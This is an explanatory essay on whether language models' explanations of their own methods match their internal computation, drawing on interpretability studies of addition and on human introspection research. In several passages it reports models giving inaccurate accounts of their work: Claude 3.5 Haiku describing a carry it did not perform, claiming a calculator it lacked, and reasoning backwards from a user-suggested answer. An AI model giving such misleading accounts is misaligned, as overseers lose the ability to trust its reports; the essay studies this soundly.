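# Whether Language Models Can Correctly Explain How to Solve the Tasks They Solve

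## What it means to solve a task and to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If a user asks one to multiply two numbers and then asks how it got the answer, its explanation will usually read like one from a textbook. But researchers have found models that answer correctly while describing a method they did not use, and models that describe the right method but fail to carry it out. These mismatches matter in practice because people rely on explanations when deciding whether to trust an answer, and some plans for overseeing AI systems depend on reading what those systems write about their own reasoning.

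Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6, gets 102, and, when asked for its method, writes "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6". This description is the model's stated procedure. We can compare it with a method that works, with what the network actually did, or with what the model does on other problems, and each comparison can give a different result.

### Three comparisons

Checking the method takes only arithmetic. For 17 × 6, "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6" gives 60 + 42 = 102, and splitting a number this way works for any multiplication, so the method is correct whether or not the model used it. "17 × 5 plus 6" gives 91, because the last term should be 17, so the method is wrong even if the model prints 102 beside it. A model can also write the correct method, "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6", and then give a wrong answer, such as 96.

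Finding out what the network did is much harder. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass. At every position in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the list, and the last layer produces a score for each token that could come next. If the model replies "102" straight away, all the multiplying happens in those updates, which the reader can't see. The internal mechanism is this hidden computation, as far as experiments can identify it. Researchers study it mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a carried digit, from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change part of that activity and observe what happens to the output. Interventions give stronger evidence, because a network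 can contain information that it never uses.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks or how closely it resembles human reasoning. They point out that a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it got there. For example, if a model used a bad method and got 91 by multiplying 17 by 5 and adding 6, the explanation "17 × 5 plus 6" would still be faithful.

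Then there is prediction. Someone who takes "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6" at face value will expect the model to handle 23 × 6 in the same way and to get 138. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model a question, for example whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would answer about a patient whose profile differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

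(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors guess right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the explanations have closed 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to about 37%. The explanations were therefore informative but far from complete, and in roughly 5 to 15% of cases they led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

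However, testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers can't replace examining how the model computes them. A model that computes 17 × 6 as 20 × 6 minus 3 × 6 gives the same answer as one that computes 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6, so an observer who believes the wrong explanation will still predict every answer. Arithmetic also leaves almost no room for improvement, because a competent model's answers are easy to predict without an explanation. The measure is more useful for judgements like the driving dilemma, where the observer has no obvious right answer to guess.

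### Four combinations, and how often chance produces them

If we set the mechanism aside for now and mark only the answer and the stated procedure as right or wrong, there are four possible results.

| | Correct method stated | Wrong method stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 102, "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6" | 102, "17 × 5 plus 6" |
| **Wrong answer** | 96, "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6" | 91, "17 × 5 plus 6" |

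Real models have made errors like the answer 96. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could flawlessly describe how to compare two decimals, digit by digit from the left, but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang attributed this to the models' architecture, which he argued makes reliable execution impossible. But he also reported that Claude Sonnet 4 worked through the same comparison correctly when it came up as a teaching example, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

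A model sometimes works through a task correctly and then gives the wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running tally. The tally is correct, but as the written working gets longer, the final answer moves away from it, to 6 at one length and 8 at a longer one. A probe can usually still recover the correct count from the network's internal activity.

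The combination of a right answer and a wrong method is easier to miss, because few people check the method once they see that the answer is right. The table also does not show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model that prints 102 and "10 × 6 plus 7 × 6" may have reached 102 some other way, and the model that got both the answer and the method wrong may have given the only faithful explanation of the four.

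How often solving and explaining match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, is a misleading measure of whether they go together. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems and explains 90% of them correctly, and the two are unrelated. Both will be right in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so they will match in 66% of cases. With those two success rates, the match rate must fall between 60% and 80%, however strongly the two are related, positively or negatively.

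Researchers who compare image classifiers with people ran into the same problem. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out. The remedy in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

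For the model above, an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.66) ÷ 0.34, or about 0.12. A kappa of 0 would mean no link and 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the link is weak despite the 70% agreement. Even a high kappa could result from difficulty alone, since hard problems may be both harder to solve and harder to explain.

Chance produces mismatches too. The same imaginary model would pair a wrong answer with a correct explanation in 27% of cases, and a right answer with a wrong explanation in 7%. Striking examples of mismatches prove that a model can fail in this way, but they don't prove that failures to solve and failures to explain are unconnected, or show how often either happens.

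### One prompt or two

The order in which a model writes its explanation and its answer limits what the explanation can be evidence of. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Zhang gives the example of 23 × 17, which a model can break into 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161 and 230 + 161 = 391. Each written line becomes part of the text that the network processes on later forward passes, so the model can use it in reaching the answer. It doesn't always do so. In the strawberry count, a model wrote a correct tally and then gave a different number. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped to produce it.

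Researchers therefore have to decide whether to ask for the answer and the explanation together. If one prompt asks for both, the request for an explanation may change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for explanations affected accuracy. If the answer comes first, the model has "102" in its context and can write a method that leads to it, even if it got the number another way. Agreement between the answer and the explanation is then weak evidence of how the model solved the problem.

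Asking for the solution and the explanation in separate conversations removes both problems. A model that sees only the question "How does one multiply 17 by 6?" has no earlier answer to justify, and its reply is a good test of whether it can state a correct method. But the reply can't report on a calculation the model did in another conversation, because the new conversation contains no record of it.

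*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) separates some of these effects. Researchers alter a model's internal activity, let the model finish a task, and then ask it to reflect. They leave the task and the model's output in view in one condition and remove them in another. If the model's reports are accurate only when it can see the text, it is probably working from the text, as any outside reader could.

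### Two sources of learning

Training is the main proposed reason that a network that can do a task might describe it wrongly. Early training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next in its training text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program, a person or another model scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a multiplication problem, the score may depend only on the final number.

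Training on text that contains "17 × 6 = 102" reinforces any internal computation that makes 102 more probable, and the text doesn't specify which computation the network should use. Text about how to multiply is written by people and describes how people multiply. One hypothesis is therefore that models learn to explain tasks largely by imitating written explanations, but learn to solve them with whatever computation produces correct output. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggested in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that this may be true of arithmetic, after Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying for a sum it had computed differently.

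Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanation of a task agree with how it solves the task. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score each response separately, so neither checks the model's answers against its explanations. They propose objectives that do. Agreement could still emerge from standard training as a by-product.

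The two sources overlap more than the hypothesis implies. Training text contains many worked solutions, which teach a model both to solve and to explain, and a model that writes out 23 × 10 and 23 × 7 before adding them may be doing just what it describes. The gap between a model's method and its explanation should therefore be widest when it answers without written working. If the hypothesis is right, a model that has learned an unusual method should also keep describing the usual one. If its explanation changed with the method, even though its training included no explanation of the new method, that would count against the hypothesis.

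Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the pure imitation view. They compared a model's explanations of its own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. They infer that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself. A simpler interpretation is that one learned tendency shapes both the answers and the explanations, without the model examining its own internal workings. On either interpretation, the model's explanations contain information specific to it that a generic textbook account would lack.

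### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain its output, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", which generates more tokens to satisfy the request. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the internal activity behind the first output. If the model has no access to these while it writes, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the request may influence the answer but the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they purport to explain. As a warning, he cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether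 court cases it had invented were real. It replied that they were and that legal databases had them.

This argument is about whether a self-report is grounded, that is, whether it would change if the internal state it describes were different. It does not affect the first of the three comparisons. An exoplanation of 17 × 6 can be a good lesson in multiplication, and Sarkar thinks such texts are useful for prompting a user to think critically. An exoplanation could even be faithful by luck, if the network happened to multiply the way textbooks teach.

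A model's explanation is another output of the same kind as its answer, but the model can draw on its earlier states when writing it. Language models keep the internal results they computed for earlier tokens, and later forward passes in the same conversation use them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report on these results. While the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first exchange, they added a pattern of activity that stands for a concept such as love or death. They then removed the pattern and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording of the exchange was the same with and without the injection, so the text held no clue. When the prompt included a document on how such access could work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% otherwise. Without the document, the figures were 0.3%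 and 0.2%. It is therefore too strong to say that a model cannot report on its earlier states, at least within one conversation, but the ability is fragile, since the same document made detection worse in a larger Llama model.

A model also seems to have access to only a small part of what goes on inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that split the internal representation of a concept into a part close to words and a remainder. The wordlike part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five candidate words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

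In another test, they gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. The model used the past tense when asked to continue the passage, but the label "past" did not appear among the representations available for report. The label did appear if they instead asked when the events took place. A network can evidently use a property of a problem without having it ready to put into words, and a carried digit in a multiplication could be such a property.

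## Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and describes the school method

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a textbook account of how it added 36 and 59. Anthropic released this small, fast model in October 2024, and in March 2025 its researchers published two papers on the model's internal workings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing the computation behind a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to a range of behaviours, from writing rhymes to refusing requests. Addition is the simplest of these behaviours and the one where we can best compare the model's explanation with its internal mechanism.

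### How to build an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position with artificial neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute made of 30 million "features" to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping the number of active features small. Each feature takes the network's state at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of the MLPs from that layer onwards. On average only 235 features are active at any one token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a number ending in 9.

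Replacing the neurons with the features gives a "replacement model", which copies the original imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% on the researchers' scale. For each prompt they study, the researchers reuse the original model's attention patterns and add error terms to make up the difference. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

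With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple multiplication. If a feature has activity a, and its connection to a later feature has weight w, it contributes a × w. The later feature adds up everything it receives:

total input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

A feature becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a pruning program keeps only the features and links that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

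The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by intervening on that model. For example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

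### Two paths to 95

The addition prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature did, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated it. They did this because they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone.

The graph shows the network computing the answer's approximate size and its last digit on separate paths. On the first path, features for adding a number of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a "lookup" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path, of medium precision, helps narrow the estimate.

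The estimate of 92 and the last digit 5 together determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the only one within 5 of 92. The estimate can therefore be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer. The network also does not need to carry a 1, because the estimate is based on both whole numbers.

| | School method | Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | endings 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
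| Rest of the answer | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | about 36 plus about 60 is near 92 |
| Order | ones, then tens | both in parallel |
| Final step | put the digits side by side | find the number near 92 that ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the lookup step is necessary. Suppose a single feature, fed directly by the two numbers, had to detect sums equal to 5. Its total input is some amount p for the first number plus some amount q for the second. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) both to be above the threshold, which we can set at zero. These two totals add up to the same amount as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of the second pair must also be above zero, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. The network avoids this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining them.

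The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

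These two answers don't show whether the network carries a digit, because a column adder that mistook the 6 for a 9 would compute 9 + 9 = 18, carry the 1 and also get 98. I think the result of suppressing the lookup feature itself is a better clue, though the researchers don't use it this way.

The model's answers then spread over a range of about five numbers, which is what a separate estimate of the whole sum would produce. Column addition without the result of 6 + 9 would be missing both the last digit and the carry, so the answers should scatter across the eighties and nineties.

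Suppressing the last-digit features also left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues give evidence of this kind less weight than changes in the model's output, because their method of intervention guarantees some of the effects on features.

The lookup feature was also active in text without a plus sign. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features also found in plain sums, including the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is strong evidence because the change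 appeared in the original model's output and the new digit matched the prediction from the graph. It also shows that the lookup feature has the same function in very different contexts.

### The model's account

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a chat, requesting a one-word answer. It wrote 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

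The model might have added differently when asked in a chat than when given "calc: 36+59=". To check, the researchers built a graph for the longer chat prompt, tracing back from the 95, and found the same input, lookup and sum features. The question about method can't have changed that computation, since it came after the 95 and the network processes text from left to right.

Anyone who follows the method in the model's reply will get 95, and will get every other sum right too. The method is also a good predictor of the model's answers, and even the errors of the school method and the network's own method can look alike. A forgotten carry gives 85, and so does an estimate that falls a little below 90. The reply is inaccurate only as an account of how the model got its answer. Its first step is partly right, because the network does combine the 6 and the 9 using something like the addition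 table that children memorise. But the graph contains nothing that corresponds to the carried 1 or to a separate sum of the tens digits.

The researchers propose that the model can add without having "metacognitive" insight into how it does so, because it learned to do sums and to explain them by different processes. The exchange fits this hypothesis well but doesn't test it. The graph is traced back from the answer, 95, so it doesn't show what produced the words "carried the 1". A graph traced back from those words might show whether any of the addition features contributed to them.

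The exchange also doesn't show whether the report is grounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements, and cites models' wrong accounts of their calculations as a failure of accuracy. Testing grounding would require altering the addition features and checking whether the explanation changed with them.

### How much one exchange can support

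Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The cases are therefore a biased sample of computations that this method happens to reveal, and can't be used to estimate how often a model's explanations are unfaithful. The success rate doesn't imply that the addition graph has a three-in-four chance of being wrong, but the mismatch comes from one exchange with one model, in one wording.

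Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare replacement models to the model organisms of biology, such as mice, which researchers study in place of the animal they care about. They accept that interventions reduce the problem of studying a substitute, since the effects appear in the original model's output. But the features that researchers manipulate are still features of the replacement model.

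This matters more for the missing carry than for the lookup feature. An intervention can show that a feature plays a part, but not that the graph is complete. The error terms could hide a step, and so could the features, because each one can write to many layers and so compress a chain of steps into one. In one graph of a smaller model, a simpler type of substitute showed a seven-step path where the type that Ameisen and colleagues prefer showed features in a single layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku might therefore perform a carry that the graph doesn't show. But the model's account would be accurate only if it reached 95 by carrying, and the interventions show that other components do much of the computation.

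Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, reports that these groups reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models, again with some missing pieces and some components that nobody could interpret. This supports the method in general, but the groups didn't repeat the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier studies had found similar combinations of rough and exact rules in other models.

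"How did you get that?" can be a request for a report of the steps taken, but after a sum it is often a request for a justification. A maths tutor who added 36 and 59 by rounding might answer a pupil by explaining how to carry. If the model's training has taught it to treat the question this way, its reply is weak evidence about whether it could report its method. The reply is still false as written, because it describes steps in the first person and the past tense. But the researchers would have had better grounds for inferring that the model lacks the ability if they had also asked it to choose between carrying and estimating, or told it that they wanted the actual process and not a method a pupil could use.

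The same paper contains a case where the model's written steps matched its mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for a longer problem, it wrote its reasoning first, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. In another version, the user suggested a final answer of 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning in the cosine problem, but the model still got the square root right. So the method doesn't always find a mismatch, and this model's accounts of its arithmetic are sometimes accurate.

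### People who misreport their own methods

One reply to the 36 + 59 exchange is that people do the same. The classic source for this view is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People who are asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, which would also have been a fair answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But people readily explain why they liked or chose something. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these explanations come from general beliefs about causes, and are correct only when those beliefs happen to fit the case.

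In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, whose task is closer to solving a sum. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

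Another of their studies comes closest to explaining why Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply sounds as it does. Students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but most students who read them said the passages had increased it. Students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effects, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported. Anyone who had been to school could likewise have written "carried the 1" on the model's behalf.

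People can defend choices they never made. In the "choice blindness" experiments that Šekrst and Geld describe, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. Their explanations differed little in language from explanations of real choices. In a later experiment, however, participants' reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and outside feedback, and misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

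Psychologists have disputed how much follows from the 1977 paper. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the studies compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person knew. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerned the causes of a decision and not the process of deciding. A shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position biased her. This distinction matters for the comparison with Claude because the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the process itself.

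The best human parallel is therefore a study of children doing arithmetic. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or can notice that the last two numbers cancel and say 18. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) explains that, to tell which method a child used, the researchers filmed and timed each answer and asked the child straight afterwards how they had found it. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and still claimed to have calculated, the researchers counted the answer as unreported use of the shortcut.

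Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. They averaged 12 seconds on the three problems before the one where they first used it without reporting it, and under 3 seconds on that one. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, these children got the right answer by an unconventional method and described a conventional one that would have worked. In both cases, researchers could discover the mismatch only with evidence of the process that didn't depend on the report.

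But the children's false reports were a brief stage on the way to correct ones. In the group that practised mainly on such problems, children used the shortcut without reporting it in 80% of the answers just before their first report of it, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. In Siegler's model, a strategy becomes reportable once the number of uses, multiplied by the average time it takes, passes a threshold, so a quick method needs more practice before a child can describe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already learned its way of adding during training but still described carrying, and nothing in the exchange suggests that a correct description would soon follow.

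The children were also an exception, since children's reports of their strategies are generally accurate. Siegler notes that reports collected immediately after a problem have proved a valid measure of strategy use in children as young as five. The claim that people also misreport their own thinking therefore fits shoppers choosing stockings much better than it fits people doing sums.

Šekrst and Geld also discuss a distinction by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon that helps explain the difference. People can often report what they attended to during a task, but explaining why they did something takes further inference. Someone who adds in columns has to keep the carried 1 in mind, and can mention it afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 95 without writing any intermediate result. For the model, the nearest equivalent to remembering the carry would be to write it down and reread it when someone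 asked about its method.

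## How open-weight models add, and whether written carries matter

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried a 1, but the graph of its computation contained no carry. Anthropic has not published the model's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the test. They mostly study open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and alter. Many use Llama 3 8B, a small model with 32 layers that Meta released in 2024. It represents every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so it has to produce 578 in one forward pass when it completes "347 + 231 =".

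If a model adds by the school method, removing the carry inside the network should lower the next digit by one and leave the others unchanged. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how these models add, and this test is a problem for all of them.

### Rules of thumb and waves

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argued that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and make every answer that fits it more likely. One neuron might respond to results between 200 and 290, another to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another to sums of two equal numbers. The right answer becomes the most likely because it fits more of the active patterns than any other, so no neuron has to compute it. For 36 + 59, a neuron for results in the nineties and one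 for results ending in 5 would be enough to favour 95.

The evidence for this account comes from interventions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) notes that switching off such neurons badly damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities mostly intact.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, proposed that models represent numbers as positions on waves of different lengths. We can picture each wave as a dial. If a dial goes round once every T numbers, the number n sits at this angle:

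angle(n) = 360° × n ÷ T

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On a dial that makes a full turn every 10 numbers, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The dial gives the last digit of 6 + 9, but it doesn't show the full turn, which corresponds to the carry.

A dial that goes round every 100 numbers puts 36 + 59 at 342°, the position of 95. But neighbouring numbers on this dial are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give 94 or 96. The faster dial can correct the last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

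According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that MLP layers mainly used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers used fast ones. They also report that the waves are causally important for the models' predictions.

Later work on Llama 3.1 8B supports both accounts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 neurons in layer 18 that use such waves to compute sums. To steer the model's answers with the waves, the researchers had to scale up their intervention tenfold, which suggests the waves alone may not override what later layers do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports ones-digit and tens-digit features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found them in the model's own neurons, so the features can't be artefacts of a replacement model.

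I don't think the two accounts conflict much. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, but we would also expect to find such a neuron in a network that represents numbers on a dial with ten positions.

### A separate circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed an account closer to the school method. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then copied a group's activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 makes 578 and 261 + 512 makes 773. If the ones-column neurons control only the last digit, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

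In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. The swaps often failed, but when they changed the answer, they mostly changed the intended digit. About 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of the groups.

This account could fit with the bag of heuristics, because some heuristics may be parts of a digit circuit. In a brief look at individual neurons, one that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to the ones group.

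All these sums avoided carries. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the ones-column activity from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. Since 7 + 5 is 12, the answer would change to 582 if the circuit passed on the carry. The intervention mostly raised the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. The researchers infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. But they had chosen the neurons using only sums without carries, so they could easily have missed neurons that respond to carries.

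*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found carries, but only with probes. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, probes could detect the form of a sum, such as whether the larger number came first, by about layer 14. They began to detect carries around the same layer, and did so almost perfectly by layer 19. They could not reliably detect the individual digits of the result until about layer 28. Yan calls the process "computation-like" but acknowledges that probes can't show whether the network uses the information they detect.

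Carries are especially easy to detect even in a network that never uses them. When the ones column produces a carry, the last digit of the sum is smaller than both of the digits added in that column, as 5 is smaller than 6 and 9 in 36 + 59 = 95. A network that gets 95 from a rough estimate and a lookup therefore has enough information to determine that there was a carry.

### Where the addition happens

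A model that reads "A + B + C =" could add A and B when it reaches B, and add C afterwards. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B needs to do this. For almost half of the layers, they replaced the activity at each number with an average over many other sums, so that no number could affect the processing of another. They then let information flow to the last token for only two layers, and made the last token do the rest alone.

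The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it could normally solve. It can evidently do all the adding at the last token, so it doesn't need to work through a sum from left to right. But the same restrictions reduced its success to 0.5% on a word problem about cookies and 0.1% on a line of Python code.

This raised the possibility that models use different neurons for the same sum in different forms. Naganna and colleagues separately identified the late-layer neurons that most affected the answer for symbols, word problems and code, and found that the three forms shared a core set. For sums that the model got right in code but wrong in symbols, they then copied the core neurons' activity from the code run into the symbol run. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

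So the parts that failed on word problems were probably those that read the problem, not those that add. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the core neurons add, because the copied activity came from a run on the same two numbers, and some of it came from layers where a probe can already decode the answer. The repair may have worked partly by copying in an answer that had already been computed.

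### The search for an internal carry

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but researchers have had trouble finding a representation of the carry inside it. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a common method, which looks for a rotation of the model's internal activity that puts the carry along a few separate directions. The method fails to find such directions. If it had found them, researchers could have taken "no carry" from another sum, inserted it into 27 + 64, and changed the answer from 91 to 81. The paper also reports "parasite features" in this task, which act through a spurious pathway to make an intervention appear to work, so even a successful swap would need further checks.

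Another approach is to infer carries from mistakes. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) counts a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an invented one. This is reasonable if the model handles each column correctly apart from the carry. But a rough estimate that is slightly off can cause the same errors, so they don't prove that a model carries.

The failures are informative because similar methods can find a carry in a network that has one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines a network trained to multiply. In up to 84% of cases, replacing a single internal vector made the network answer as if the carry into a column had changed. A language model might still carry in a way that is too scattered for these methods to isolate.

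### Three training stages of one model

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries both inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and in its written working. The model's developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. The first was trained to imitate example responses, the second was also trained on comparisons between better and worse responses, and the final version then received reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Dalton gave each version 384 sums with two, four or six digits, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step working.

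At the end of the prompt, probes correctly judged whether a column would receive a carry in 71% of cases for the first-stage model and 74% for the final-stage model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 57%. Two thirds of the way through the written working, the probes did little or no better than guessing. These results are much weaker than Yan's, perhaps because Dalton trained each probe on fewer than 200 sums and included longer numbers. Still, they suggest that later training made little difference to the information about carries inside the network.

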